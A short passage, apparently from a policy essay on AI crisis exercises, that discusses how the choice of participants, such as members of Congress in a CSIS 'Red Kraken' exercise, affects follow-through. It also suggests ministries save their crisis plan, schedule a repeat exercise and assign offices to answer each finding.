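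The choice of participants also affects how likely a finding is to be acted on. A junior analyst who notices a missing legal power has to persuade somebody else to ask for it. The members of Congress who played in CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026 could propose the legislation themselves, if they remembered the problem and cared enough to spend time on it. They would still need other members' votes, and a department would have to carry out the law.

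Before running an AI exercise, a ministry could save a copy of its current crisis plan, set a date for a repeat exercise, and ask a senior official to agree to answer each finding in writing. The official should be free to reject a finding, because some will be wrong and others will cost too much. For each accepted finding, an office would take responsibility and report its progress to a body that would survive a reorganisation, such as a parliamentary committee. If the repeat exercise shows that a problem remains, the ministry will know which office to ask about it.
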